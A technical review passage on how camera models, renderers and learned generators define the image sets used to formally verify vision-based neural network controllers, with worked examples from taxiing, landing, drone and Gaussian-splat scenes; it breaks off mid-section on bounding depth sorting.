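# Renderers, simulators and learned generators as sources of input sets for neural network verification

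## How a range of conditions becomes a set of images to verify

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to show that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in a given set, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. For networks that read camera images, much of the difficulty lies in defining that set. An engineer can easily state the conditions of interest, such as a range of runway positions, headings and light levels. But the network receives only a grid of pixel values, so someone must work out which grids those conditions can produce.

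That collection of images is the *input set* of the proof. An *image source* is any function that maps conditions to images and so defines an input set. There are two broad kinds. People write the operations and constants of a *programmed renderer* from geometry and optics, while training fits the parameters of a *learned generator* to example images.

### What a verifier takes in and returns

*A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) splits a formal verification problem into a system, its environment, and a specification of correct behaviour. In robustness studies, the network is usually the system and the environment is an adversary who perturbs its input.

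Software tools take such problems in a standard form. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest in which each problem consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. A tool can prove that the output condition holds for every input that meets the input condition, find a counterexample that meets the input condition but breaks the output condition, or stop without an answer. *Falsification*, the search for a counterexample, can refute a property but never prove it, because an untried input might still fail.

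The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 of them with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. Counterexamples are easier to check, because each one is an input that anybody can run the network on. For a proof, a tool usually reports only the verdict, and the organisers name checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

### Why a ball of pixels is not enough

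The most common input condition for image networks is a pixel ball, which contains every image made by changing each pixel value of one photograph independently by at most a small radius. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the usual radii are 1/255, 2/255 and 8/255, or one, two and eight steps of an ordinary 8-bit image. Even these small radii are demanding. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the best network that Ladner and colleagues list for radius 2/255 is provably right throughout the ball for 66% of test images. The best network listed for 8/255 achieves this for 35%.

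Suppose the property concerns every view of a runway from within ten metres of the centreline. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) point out in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that a slight change of camera angle can alter every pixel in the image, and that a ball wide enough to contain the result would be too loose to be useful.

*Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (Yang and Rinard, 2019) uses a simple road scene in which the side lines have brightness 1.0 and the road surface 0.3. When the camera shifts enough for a pixel to move from a line to the road, its value drops by 0.7, which is more than twenty times the largest of the usual radii. A ball wide enough to allow that change also contains the picture with all the lines painted out, and pictures with the lines somewhere else entirely. The correct answers for those pictures are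 different or don't exist, so no network could satisfy the property.

Many small balls in place of one large one run into numbers. One problem set in the 2026 competition, MetaRoom, gives per-pixel ranges for a camera that moves indoors, and the moves are around a hundredth of a millimetre either way. At that size it would take a million boxes to span the twenty metres across a runway, before any change of heading. (A room changes faster with camera position than an open runway does, so the count is only an indication.)

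A pixel ball also has a known right answer only at its centre, because somebody labelled the original photograph but not its neighbours. Yang and Rinard point out that a robustness proof shows that the output is stable around a chosen image, but a stable output can still be wrong. Writing the true set directly in pixel values doesn't solve this either, because the engineer would have to define every grid of numbers that looks like a runway.

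### The taxiing task

One task recurs in this literature and serves as the running example from here on. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) set out to verify a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The aircraft, a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan with a camera on its right wing, rolls at 5 m/s down runway 04 of Grant County International Airport. The images come from the flight simulator X-Plane 11. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) takes up the same task and gives the original frames as 200 × 360 colour pixels. Preprocessing crops each frame and shrinks it to 8 × 16 grey values, 128 in all.

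Two quantities describe where the aircraft is. The crosstrack position *p* is its sideways distance from the centreline in metres, and the heading error *θ* is the angle between its direction of travel and the centreline. The network estimates both from the image, and a fixed rule turns the estimates into a steering angle:

φ = −0.74 p − 0.44 θ

The aircraft then moves. Over a time step Δt,

p becomes p + v Δt sin θ, and θ becomes θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ,

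where *v* is the speed and *L*, 5 m, is the distance between front and back wheels. At a heading error of 10° the aircraft drifts sideways by about 0.87 m each second. The runway's edges lie 10 m either side of the centreline. Katz and colleagues wanted to prove that the aircraft never crosses them, and that the controller brings it towards the middle.

Position and heading do not completely determine the image. The centreline is a row of painted dashes, and whether a dash is in view depends on how far along the runway the aircraft has rolled, which the two numbers do not include. Skid marks and lighting also vary.

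### States, latents and the input set

All the work in this field fits one definition. Let *S* be a set of *states*, where a state collects the physical quantities that fix the situation. In the taxiing task a state is a pair (p, θ), and *S* might be all pairs with p between −10 and 10 m and θ between −10° and 10°. Let *Z* be a set of *latents*, extra inputs that account for differences between images of the same state. An image source *g* takes a state and a latent and returns an image. The input set is then

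g(S × Z) = { g(s, z) : s in S, z in Z },

every image that the source can produce from any permitted state and any permitted latent. If the source returns exactly one image per state, as a plain geometric camera model does, *Z* has a single element and drops out.

Yang and Rinard introduced this way of defining correctness. They specified a state space and an "observation process", a mapping from each state to the images a camera could take there. The mapping determines which images the definition covers and the right answer for each, because the quantity the network should report is a property of the state that produced the image. If λ(s) is that quantity, a typical requirement is that the network's output for g(s, z) be within some tolerance of λ(s) for every s and z.

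Two different states can produce the same image, which limits the accuracy any network can achieve. In that case, Yang and Rinard measure the error against the possible true answer furthest from the output. If two positions a metre apart gave identical images, no network could achieve a worst-case error below half a metre.

An engineer can then join the source g to the network *f* under test by *composition*. The image that g produces goes straight into f, and the verifier analyzes f(g(s, z)) as one function from conditions to outputs. Katz and colleagues use a learned generator with two latents, so four numbers replace the 128 pixel inputs, and a statement about runway positions becomes an ordinary input condition. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, observe that a controller that reads the state directly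 is the special case where g outputs the state unchanged. Methods for those simpler controllers therefore extend to controllers that use a camera.

### Bounds and cells

Infinitely many images cannot be checked one at a time, so verifiers work with ranges. Suppose a camera has only two pixels, with brightness a = 0.5 + 0.1p and b = 0.5 − 0.1p, where the position p is between −1 and 1 m, and a network adds them. The true output is 1 at every position. A verifier that first computes each pixel's range gets 0.4 to 0.6 for both, and from these calculates that the sum lies between 0.8 and 1.2. This range is a *sound bound*, meaning that it is certain to contain every value that can occur but may also contain values that cannot. It is wider than necessary here because the two pixel ranges allow pairs such as (0.6, 0.6), which no position produces.

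A verifier can compute a tighter bound if it carries each pixel forward as a formula in p. The two p terms then cancel in the sum, and the bound is exactly 1. Composition is attractive because it preserves the link between pixels that change for a common reason when they enter the network.

Linear bound propagation applies the same idea to whole networks. The verifier bounds each operation above and below by linear functions of its inputs, combines these bounds through the network, and computes the largest and smallest values they allow over the input range. Bounding additions and multiplications by constants loses no accuracy, but bounding a function that bends does. For example, the common ReLU unit returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. For inputs between −1 and 3, the tightest straight line above it rises from 0 to 3, so at input 0 the bound is 0.75 although the true value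 is 0.

Narrower ranges give tighter bounds. In the two-pixel example, restricting p to the range 0–1 m shrinks the cruder estimate to 0.9–1.1, half its former width. Verifiers therefore split the range of conditions into *cells*, bound each one separately, and split again any cell whose bounds are too loose to decide. This is called branch and bound. The best tools in the 2026 competition combine it with linear bound propagation on graphics processors, and can also split on whether a given ReLU unit is on or off.

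Dividing a range of conditions into cells works only when there are few dimensions. Katz and colleagues divide the range of each of the two state variables into 128 parts, which gives 16,384 cells. Dividing the range of each of the 128 pixels into two parts would give about 3.4 × 10³⁸ cells.

### The closed loop

A bound on the network's output for single images establishes only an open-loop property. Whether the aircraft stays on the runway depends on the *closed loop*, the cycle in which each image leads to a steering command, the command changes the aircraft's state, and the new state determines the next image.

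Katz and colleagues bound the steering angles possible in each cell, then use the equations of motion to find which cells the aircraft could occupy next. They first mark the unsafe cells, which are those off the runway. They then mark any cell from which the aircraft could move next into a marked cell, and repeat this until no new cells are marked. An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell provably stays on the runway. The method can't determine whether a marked cell on the runway is safe, because the bounds may include steering angles that never occur.

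The slack builds up because each step starts from the previous step's loose result. As ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues emphasise, a controller that acts more often usually steers better, but the extra steps shrink the region that existing methods can prove safe. Sixteen seconds of taxiing takes 16 rounds of the loop at one decision per second and 320 at twenty.

The analysis must also specify how the latents can change between steps. Akinwande and colleagues let z take any value in Z at each step, independently of its earlier values. Their proofs therefore cover light that flickers from frame to frame as well as constant light, which makes the results stronger and harder to obtain.

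### Three claims behind every result

When a paper reports that a vision network is safe over some range of conditions, it rests on three separate claims:

1. The network behaves correctly on the set of images that the verifier computed.
2. That computed set contains every image g can produce from S and Z.
3. The images g can produce cover what the real camera will deliver under those conditions.

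When g and f are composed, the verifier may never list the computed set explicitly as pixel ranges. It uses bounds on the values passing from g to f instead, and the same logic applies.

Verifiers establish at most the first two claims. Yang and Rinard give four conditions that together make a proof of these claims sound for g: the cells must cover the state space, each cell's range of correct answers must include the correct answer for every state in the cell, its pixel ranges must contain every image from the cell, and its output range must contain the network's output for every image within those pixel ranges.

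In practice, verification tools can still give wrong results. Many algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while real networks run on rounded numbers. Software also has bugs, and eight of the thirteen tools that Ladner and colleagues evaluated had at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample. Some tools also report that a property holds without proving it. SobolBox, one of the thirteen, estimates output ranges from samples and optimisation, and its developer describes such verdicts as high-confidence but unsound.

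Computing on f and g cannot establish the claim about the camera, because neither includes the camera. During verification g is a *surrogate*, an image source that stands in for the real camera, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their surrogate to the camera it replaces. Estornell and colleagues object to learned generators on this ground, warning that methods built on them may not produce true outer bounds. The objection is right about the camera, though a verifier can still soundly bound the images that a learned generator itself produces. Programmed renderers have the same problem. Yang and Rinard trained and verified their network on images from the same idealised camera, so coverage holds by construction in that idealised world but is unproven for any physical road.

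The *realism gap* is the difference between the images a source can produce and those the real camera captures. In the taxiing task, this gap has two parts because the generator of Katz and colleagues approximates X-Plane's images, which themselves approximate the view from the wing of a Cessna.

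## Camera models written as equations

When a scene contains only a few flat shapes, its image source can be written out in full on one page. One formula gives the point where each pixel's line of sight lands, and a short table gives the brightness there. A verifier can bound the images using the formula and table, without example photographs.

### Tiler and the road scene

Yang and Rinard built a verifier called Tiler and tried it on the road scene with the bright side lines. The camera sits 20 units above a flat, straight road, where a unit is roughly 5 cm. The state consists of the camera's sideways offset δ, from −40 to 40 units, and its viewing angle θ, from −60° to 60°. A small convolutional network looks at a 32 × 32 grey image and estimates both numbers. Tiler bounds its error in five steps:

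1. Divide the state space into cells, here 0.1 units by 0.1°.
2. Note the range of correct answers in each cell, which is just the cell's own extent in δ and θ.
3. Find the range of brightness that each pixel can take as the camera moves over the cell.
4. Compute the smallest and largest outputs that the network can give for any image within those pixel ranges.
5. Compare the outputs with the correct answers. The largest possible disagreement is the error bound for the cell.

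The camera geometry enters at step 3. Each pixel has a ray that runs from the camera through the pixel's centre and out into the scene. In the upper half of the image the rays meet only sky, with brightness 0. In the lower half they meet the road. Counting rows *i* from the top and columns *j* from the left, both from 0, the pixel lies a = 0.16(j − 15.5) to the right of the image centre and b = 0.16(i − 15.5) below it. Multiplying out the matrices that Yang and Rinard give, the ray lands at the sideways position

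X = δ + 20 (a cos θ − sin θ) / b.

The distance along the road doesn't matter, because the road looks the same along its whole length.

Take the pixel in row 20 and column 16, for which a = 0.08 and b = 0.72, and the cell with δ between 0 and 0.1 and θ between 0° and 0.1°. The centreline is 4 units wide with brightness 0.7, and the road beside it has brightness 0.3. The edge between them is a ramp, on which brightness falls steadily from 0.7 at X = 1 to 0.3 at X = 3. At the four corners of the cell the pixel sees the following:

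| Offset δ | Angle θ | Landing point X | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 2.222 | 0.456 |
| 0.1 | 0° | 2.322 | 0.436 |
| 0 | 0.1° | 2.174 | 0.465 |
| 0.1 | 0.1° | 2.274 | 0.445 |

X can be largest or smallest only at a corner of the cell or at an angle where the ray points straight across the road, and this cell contains no such angle. Checking the four corners therefore shows that the pixel's brightness lies between 0.436 and 0.465, a range about as wide as a pixel ball of radius 4/255.

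Other pixels in the same cell have very different ranges. Where the ray stays on plain road, the range has zero width. In the row just under the horizon, b is only 0.08, so a turn of 0.1° moves the landing point by more than 0.4 units. If the ray falls on the edge of a side line there, the brightness can change by nearly 0.19. The ramps keep this change much smaller than it would be with a sharp edge, where a pixel's brightness would jump by the full difference between line and road in any cell where its landing point crossed the edge.

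For step 4, Yang and Rinard wrote the network as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables can only be 0 or 1, here indicating whether a ReLU is on or off. The solver then finds the exact minimum and maximum of each output over the pixel ranges. But the ranges treat pixels as independent, so Tiler loses the link between pixels that composition would keep, and uses small cells to limit the resulting loss of precision.

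The comparison in step 5 loosens the bound a little more. Suppose the true offset in a cell ranges from 0 to 0.1 and the network's output ranges from −0.5 to 0.9. The bound is the larger of 0.9 − 0 and 0.1 − (−0.5), which is 0.9. Even a perfect network would get a bound of 0.1, the width of the cell.

### What the road-scene proof established

The grid has 800 × 1,200 = 960,000 cells. Each cell needs four optimisation problems, a minimum and a maximum for each of the two outputs. Solving them took about 15 hours on 40 processors, or a little over half a second of processor time per problem.

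Over the whole state space, the offset error is at most 12.66 units and the angle error is at most 7.13°. On the suggested scale, 12.66 units is about 63 cm, on a road with 2.5 m lanes. For 99% of the state space, the offset error is at most 2.65 units, or 13 cm.

Yang and Rinard also sampled camera positions inside each cell to see how loose the bounds were. The largest offset error they found was 9.12 units, so the true maximum is between 9.12 and the bound of 12.66. The maximum angle error is between 4.08° and 7.13°. The network makes large errors in most of the regions with large bounds, so a better network would improve the bounds more than a tighter verifier would.

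Smaller cells gave tighter bounds. Among cell sizes from 0.05 to 0.8, the total running time was lowest at about 0.2. Smaller cells create more problems to solve, while larger cells make each problem much harder because wider pixel ranges leave more ReLUs that could be either on or off.

If the camera's height also varied, over 100 steps, the calculation would take about two months at the same speed. Yang and Rinard expect the technique to suit problems with few state variables and an observation process that people can model precisely. They know of no practical way to decide whether the camera could have produced a given image. However, it is easy to check whether the image falls inside the pixel ranges of some cell, and the system could do this while running. An image that passes is at least close to one for which the network is provably accurate.

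### A laser scanner that needs no approximation

For some sensors, geometry gives the image exactly, with no ranges. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018) considered a robot that moves on a flat floor among straight-sided obstacles. Its LiDAR scanner sends out laser beams in fixed directions and measures the distance to whatever each beam hits.

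Suppose a wall runs along x = 10 and a beam leaves the robot at angle θ. The beam strikes the wall at a point 10 − x ahead of the robot and (10 − x) tan θ to its side. Since θ is constant, both distances are linear in the robot's position until the beam misses the end of the wall and hits something else.

Sun and colleagues therefore divide the floor into regions within which each beam hits the same wall from every position. To find the boundaries, they draw a line from each obstacle corner backwards along every beam direction until it meets another obstacle. When a robot crosses such a line, one beam jumps from one surface to another. Inside a region, the whole scan is one linear formula, which a solver can combine with the equations of a ReLU network without losing accuracy.

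The drawback is the number of regions, which rose from 137 with 12 corners and 8 beams to 142,487 with 298 beams, about as many as real scanners have. Computing the regions took under 90 seconds, but the solver must still analyse the network over them. The formula also assumes a fixed heading, because the angles would otherwise vary too. Sun and colleagues left uncertainty in the scanner's measurements to future work.

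### NNLander-VeriF: a camera made of ReLUs

A camera is hard to represent as a ReLU network because it divides by distance. For example, a point 10 m to the side appears twice as far from the image centre at 100 m as at 200 m. ReLU networks compute only piecewise linear functions, so they can approximate this division but not reproduce it exactly.

In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) built a geometric camera model for an aircraft that lands by camera. They objected that earlier models of perception had been tested only on samples, and they wanted one that a verifier could use even though the controller was learned. The state consists of the aircraft's position across the runway, its position along the runway, its altitude and its pitch. The scene consists of the runway's two side lines, and each pixel is 1 if a line passes through it and 0 otherwise.

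Santa Cruz and Shoukry describe the aircraft's state using the camera-image coordinates of the two ends of a runway line, (ζ₁, ζ₂) for the near end and (ζ₃, ζ₄) for the far end, instead of metres and radians. They say that each aircraft state corresponds to exactly one set of these coordinates, so a safety property proved in one description holds in the other. This moves the division by distance from the image source to the equations of motion, which must convert the coordinates to metres and back at every step.

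The image source then only has to draw a straight line between two known points. A pixel should be 1 if the line crosses any of its four edges. For an edge from corner A to corner B, the test uses four numbers. O₁ and O₂ indicate which side of the pixel edge each end of the runway line is on, and O₃ and O₄ indicate which side of the runway line each corner is on. The segments cross if O₁ and O₂ have opposite signs and O₃ and O₄ do too.

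For example, suppose a runway line appears in the image from (1, 2) to (5, 3), and a pixel edge runs from (3, 2) to (3, 3). The formulas give O₁ = 2 and O₂ = −2, then O₃ = −2 and O₄ = 2. Both pairs have opposite signs, so the line crosses the edge and the pixel lights up.

A ReLU network with weights set by hand can compute all of this, given one extra input. Two numbers a and b have the same sign exactly when |a + b| − |a| − |b| = 0, and an absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs, max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0). The formulas for O₃ and O₄ contain the product term ζ₁ζ₄ − ζ₂ζ₃, which a ReLU network can't compute exactly, so Santa Cruz and Shoukry supply it as a fifth input, ζ₅. The remaining operations are all linear or ReLUs.

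The construction needs 68 ReLUs per pixel for each runway line, so one line in a 16 × 16 image takes 17,408. That is 68 times as many as in the controller under test, which has two layers of 128. At 640 × 480 pixels, one line would need about 21 million.

### Which landings the verifier checked

Joining the hand-built camera model to the controller gives a single network that maps image coordinates to a pitch command. Unlike Tiler, this keeps the relationship between pixels. Santa Cruz and Shoukry divided the coordinate space into 16³ = 4,096 cubes, each one pixel wide. A cube covers a small range of aircraft positions near the runway and a much larger range far from it.

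They handled the closed loop in two stages. In the first, they computed which cubes the aircraft could reach from each cube if its commands varied by at most μ within a cube, and looked for the largest μ at which the aircraft still avoided a chosen unsafe region. They arrived at 1.1 radians per second (about 63° per second), a generous allowance for a pitch rate. This stage covered 20 steps of 0.1 seconds each, or two seconds of flight. In the second stage, a verifier called PeregriNN checked whether the joined network's commands stay within μ of the command at the cube's centre.

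The safety argument holds only if this second check succeeds in every cube. Santa Cruz and Shoukry report running times for 100 randomly chosen cubes and for cubes 1 to 500, which together make up at most 600 of the 4,096. At the average of 76 seconds per cube, checking the full grid would take about three and a half days. They conclude that the network is safe, but the runs they document cover less than 15% of the space.

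They acknowledge three limitations. The image must be a piecewise linear function of the coordinates, which real scenes may not allow. The model doesn't include noise, and the computation required grows with the number of pixels. Estornell and colleagues add that exactness limits the method to one kind of image change, a rotation combined with a shift.

### From checking an estimator to building one

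A follow-up, *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2023), makes the same generator part of the estimator. It divides a small range of camera states into 27 regions. For each region, it bounds the images that the runway could produce and keeps a mask of every pixel the runway might light. At run time, the system applies all 27 masks to the picture and identifies the camera's region by checking which result contains lines at the right angles and positions. If a separately trained network gives an estimate outside that region, the system substitutes the region's centre.

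This version worked on 640 × 480-pixel images from an event camera, which reports changes in brightness at each pixel instead of recording full frames. Building the masks and filters took about 20 minutes per region, or 9 hours in all. The runway was a model 20 cm wide and 30 cm long.

Because real pictures contain other objects, the guarantee assumes that nothing else in the picture looks like the runway and that no stray pixels light up in the band where the runway could appear. The second assumption is hard to meet with a noisy sensor, since a single stray pixel next to the runway violates it.

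### Geometric generative models

*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) extends the approach from lines to filled shapes and from four state variables to all six, three for the camera's position and three for its orientation. The object in view must be flat and made of polygons, such as a road sign or the markings on a runway. The images are still binary. As before, the generator's constants come from the camera's specifications and the object's dimensions rather than from training.

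To decide whether a pixel lies inside a convex polygon, the generator computes one number per edge, whose sign shows which side of the edge the pixel is on. The pixel is inside if all the signs agree, in which case the sum of the absolute values equals the absolute value of the sum. For a triangle with values −3, −5 and −2, both are 10, so the pixel is inside. If the last value were +2, they would be 10 and 6, and the pixel would be outside. For a polygon with *n* corners, this test needs 2n + 2 ReLUs per pixel. At 640 × 480, a sign with 9 corners needs about 6 million ReLUs, and a set of runway markings with 76 corners needs 47 million.

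No verifier reasons through a network of that size here. Santa Cruz and colleagues instead trained a network to estimate the camera's pose from generated images, ran it on a dense grid of poses, and added a margin for the poses in between. Their bound on the error is

(δ + η)(L_g L_f + 1) + ε.

Here ε is the largest error on the grid, η is the grid spacing, and δ is the greatest distance between two poses that give the same image (this δ is unrelated to the offset in Tiler). L_g and L_f are the Lipschitz constants of the generator and the estimator, which cap how fast each one's output can change as its input changes. Every pose lies within η of a grid pose, so its image and the resulting estimate can't differ much from those at the grid pose.

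For the road sign, the grid had 1.58 million poses, spaced 50 mm and 5° apart. With δ = 0, L_g = 1 and L_f = 0.1651, the bound on position error is 50 × 1.1651 + 375.4 = 433.7 mm. This is loose for a camera 0.35 to 1.5 m from the sign, and most of the bound is error the network made on the grid. For the runway markings, viewed from 1.2 to 4 m, the bound is just over 2 m.

The margin depends on L_g, a limit on how much the image changes for each millimetre of camera movement. With binary pixels, no finite L_g exists, because at the pose where a pixel flips, an arbitrarily small movement changes the image by a whole pixel. The value of 1 therefore can't be right. Soft edges, like the ramps in the Tiler scene, would make a finite L_g possible. The value of δ is also doubtful, because it comes from a grid on which no two poses gave the same image, although Santa Cruz and colleagues note that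 poses very close together must do so. Their 500,000 test poses for each object came from the same grid, so they don't test the poses in between. The results are good evidence about performance on the grid, but they aren't a proof for every pose.

Requiring a small L_f also reduces accuracy. The estimator's median position error on the sign was 57.3 mm. The best conventional method in the comparison, which matches corners of the sign to points in the image, had a median error of 3.7 mm on the 84% of poses that it could resolve. But its orientation errors reached 66°, compared with a maximum of 11.5° for the trained estimator.

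### Noise and a real camera

Unlike the 2022 model, this one allows for noise by letting up to a set number of pixels be wrong, in any arrangement. This allowance could help account for differences between generated images and those from a real camera. If *n* pixels are wrong, the bound grows by L_f √n. For the road sign, 100 wrong pixels would add only 1.65 mm. The allowance doesn't cover a large object in front of the sign or a change of lighting across the whole picture. The system removes background clutter separately, with masks like those of 2023.

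Santa Cruz and colleagues tested the generator against an event camera, using a motion-capture system for the true poses. They collected brightness changes over windows of 100 milliseconds, averaged ten such frames, converted the result to black and white, and removed small specks. The corners of the real sign lay within about 3 pixels of the generated ones at 640 × 480. The test with clutter used the runway target and the same 27 regions as in 2023, again with 1,320 frames. The paper shows twelve of them, all with errors inside the certified bounds. Only three of the six pose variables changed in this test, two by 20 cm and the third by 0.2 radians.

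Santa Cruz and colleagues state that an ordinary renderer could produce the same ideal images. Writing the camera as a network makes its every operation and constant open to analysis. The benefit was clearest in 2022, when a verifier analyzed the camera's weights together with the controller's. The 2026 method mostly runs the generator at grid poses, where an ordinary renderer could be used instead.

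Someone measured and entered every object in these scenes by hand, and few scenes have more than one. Estornell and colleagues allow several moving parts by splitting the image into objects, each with its own rotation or shift that depends on the state. In a two-armed pendulum, for example, the second arm rotates about a joint that moves with the first. They bound each object's pixels by linear functions, then layer the objects back into one image. These movements are two-dimensional, however. A camera moving through a three-dimensional scene also changes which surfaces hide others, a problem for renderers that handle richer scenes.

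## Bounding every pixel of a detailed scene as the camera moves

A street or a forest contains thousands of surfaces, and as the camera moves, some disappear behind others. Writing a formula by hand for each pixel of such a scene isn't practical. Researchers instead start with an existing method of making images and compute a range for each pixel that is certain to contain every colour it can show while the camera moves within a given region. They have done this for triangle meshes, scenes fitted to photographs, and single photographs that a formula warps into new views.

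### Camera positions that give identical images

Computer graphics usually describes a scene as a mesh, a collection of coloured triangles. *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that a simple renderer can draw exactly the same image of a mesh from different camera positions. The renderer finds the pixel containing each corner of a triangle, moves the corner to the top left of that pixel, and colours every pixel whose centre lies inside the resulting shape. Where triangles overlap, it draws the nearest one. The image therefore stays the same as long as every corner stays in its pixel and no triangle passes in front of another.

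Habeeb and colleagues define an *invariant region* as a set of camera positions that all give the same image. A network's output is constant across such a region, so running the network once is enough to check the whole region, without analyzing the network's weights. The basic method worked in scenes with around 100 triangles.

Larger scenes have too many regions to enumerate. The drone camera in these experiments has a focal length of 35 mm and a sensor 25 mm wide. In an image 49 pixels wide, a corner 10 m away moves into the next pixel every time the camera moves 15 cm sideways. If the scene has 2,000 corners at that distance, one of them changes pixel about every 0.07 mm of camera movement. On a scene of buildings with 5,187 edges, the tool found only 22 regions in more than nine hours, starting from a single cubic centimetre of camera positions.

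### Interval images

To reach larger scenes, Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, gave up exact images for ranges. An *interval image* stores a lowest and a highest value of red, green and blue for each pixel. Tiler computed similar ranges in grey for a flat road where nothing hid anything else. In a mesh scene the ranges must also account for triangles that block each other, and the algorithm does so in this order:

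1. Take one triangle on its own and find the different pictures of it that the camera can take from the region. A single triangle has only a few.
2. For each pixel, note the range of colours and the range of depths over those pictures. If the triangle misses the pixel in some of them, add the background colour and extend the depth range to infinity.
3. Do the same for every other triangle.
4. At each pixel, find the smallest far end of any depth range. Discard every triangle whose near end lies beyond it, because something closer always hides that triangle.
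5. Merge the colour ranges of the triangles that remain.

Habeeb and colleagues illustrate this with a red triangle in front of a green one on a white background. One pixel is red in every picture of the red triangle, at a depth of 10 to 10.5. The green triangle is never closer than 20, so the algorithm discards it and the pixel is pure red. At another pixel, near the red triangle's edge, some pictures show red and others show background, so the depth range runs from 10 to infinity and the algorithm can't discard the green triangle. That pixel can only be red, green or white, but the merged range runs from 0 to 255 in all three channels, which allows every colour.

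This looseness is common in finely divided meshes. Suppose two triangles in a wall share an edge that crosses a pixel as the camera moves. One of them always covers the pixel, but neither covers it from every position, so both depth ranges extend to infinity. The pixel's colour range then includes colours from behind the wall, as far back as the first triangle that covers the pixel from every camera position.

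### Flying through a mesh

Habeeb and colleagues used interval images to verify a closed-loop system. Their main example is a drone that follows a road, steered by a network that outputs left, straight or right. A second example is a warehouse robot that follows a yellow line. In both, the camera always faces the same way, so a command to go left moves the vehicle sideways without turning it.

The tool CamVerif begins with a small cube of positions and computes its interval image. The verifier α,β-CROWN then determines, for each of the three directions, whether any image within the ranges could make the network choose it. CamVerif moves the whole cube in every direction that remains possible, and repeats these steps until all the cubes reach the target or one of them touches an obstacle.

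A detected collision may be real or may result from loose bounds. To find out which, CamVerif traces the collision back along the path to an earlier cube, splits the relevant part into smaller pieces and analyses those. If doubt remains, it uses invariant regions, which are exact. Given enough time, the method therefore returns the correct verdict, provided that the vehicle advances by some minimum distance at every step.

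CamVerif settled 28 cases, while the exact method settled 15 and did not finish on any of the eleven largest scenes. Verifying 10.5 m of flight in the largest scene, which had 95,850 edges, took a little over three days. Five runs over 25.5 m had no verdict after 20 hours.

The number of moves ruled out measures how much the images contributed to each proof. In a scene with 36 edges, CamVerif computed 12 interval images and ruled out 24 of the 36 possible moves, which left one direction at every step. In a model of London streets with 68,400 edges, it ruled out none of the 1,209 possible moves, so every direction stayed possible at every step, and none led to a collision. That proof would hold for any network that outputs one of the three directions, so it gives no evidence that this network interprets the street images correctly. In the largest scene, CamVerif ruled out 5 of 1,191 moves.

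### Scenes fitted to photographs

Someone has to build a mesh, usually in a design program, but a *Gaussian splat* scene is made from photographs. It consists of many soft coloured blobs called Gaussians, each with a position, a colour, an opacity, and a covariance matrix that sets its size, stretch and orientation. Training adjusts these numbers until the rendered views match the photographs.

After training, a fixed program draws the images. People wrote the program's operations, but training set most of its constants, so a splat scene falls between a programmed renderer and a learned generator. A verifier can treat it like a programmed renderer, because the camera's position and orientation are explicit inputs and every step is a known formula.

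Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Rendering*, wrote AbstractSplat, which bounds all the images of a splat scene over a range of camera poses. The ordinary program colours a pixel in four steps:

1. It converts each Gaussian from world coordinates to camera coordinates, by a shift and a rotation.
2. It projects each Gaussian onto the image plane, where the blob becomes a flat, blurred ellipse, and keeps its distance as the depth.
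3. It computes each Gaussian's effective opacity at the pixel, which is its own opacity multiplied by a bell curve that falls away from the centre of the ellipse.
4. It sorts the Gaussians by depth and blends their colours from front to back.

If Gaussian *i* has colour cᵢ and effective opacity aᵢ, the blended colour is

Σᵢ cᵢ aᵢ Πⱼ (1 − aⱼ),

where the product runs over the Gaussians *j* in front of *i*. A red one with effective opacity 0.6 in front of a green one with 0.5 gives 0.6 of red and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 of green.

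AbstractSplat replaces every quantity in this program with upper and lower bounds that are linear in the camera pose. The first two steps need only operations that linear bound propagation handles well. The other two contain a matrix inversion and a sort, which both make the bounds loose.

### Repairing the inversion

The bell curve in step 3 depends on the inverse of a 2 × 2 covariance matrix. The usual formula for the inverse divides by the determinant, so if the possible determinants include values close to zero, the range of the quotient becomes very wide. Li and colleagues replace the formula with a Taylor expansion around a fixed matrix from the middle of the range of possible covariance matrices.

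With single numbers, one can replace division by 1 + d with the series 1 − d + d² − d³ and so on, which needs only addition and multiplication. If d is at most 0.2 in size and the series stops after d⁸, the error is at most 0.2⁹/0.8, which is less than one millionth. AbstractSplat uses order eight by default and adds the error to its bounds, so they remain sound. The series converges only when the deviation is small enough, so the program splits wider ranges until it is.

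Li and colleagues tried this on a matrix whose entries each varied by at most a few tenths. The usual formula gave bounds on the inverse with a total width of 1.22, while the expansion gave 0.70. Sampling gave a width of 0.66, so the expansion's bounds were nearly tight.

### Repairing the sort

Sorting can make the bounds loose when the camera's movement can change the order of two Gaussians. Suppose that either the red or the green Gaussian from the earlier example may be in front. A verifier that bounds each place in the sorted list separately must allow for red, with opacity up to 0.6, in both places. The opacity in the front place may be as low as 0.5, which lets half of the back Gaussian's contribution through. The upper bound on red is then 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which counts the one red Gaussian twice and exceeds the true maximum of 0.6.

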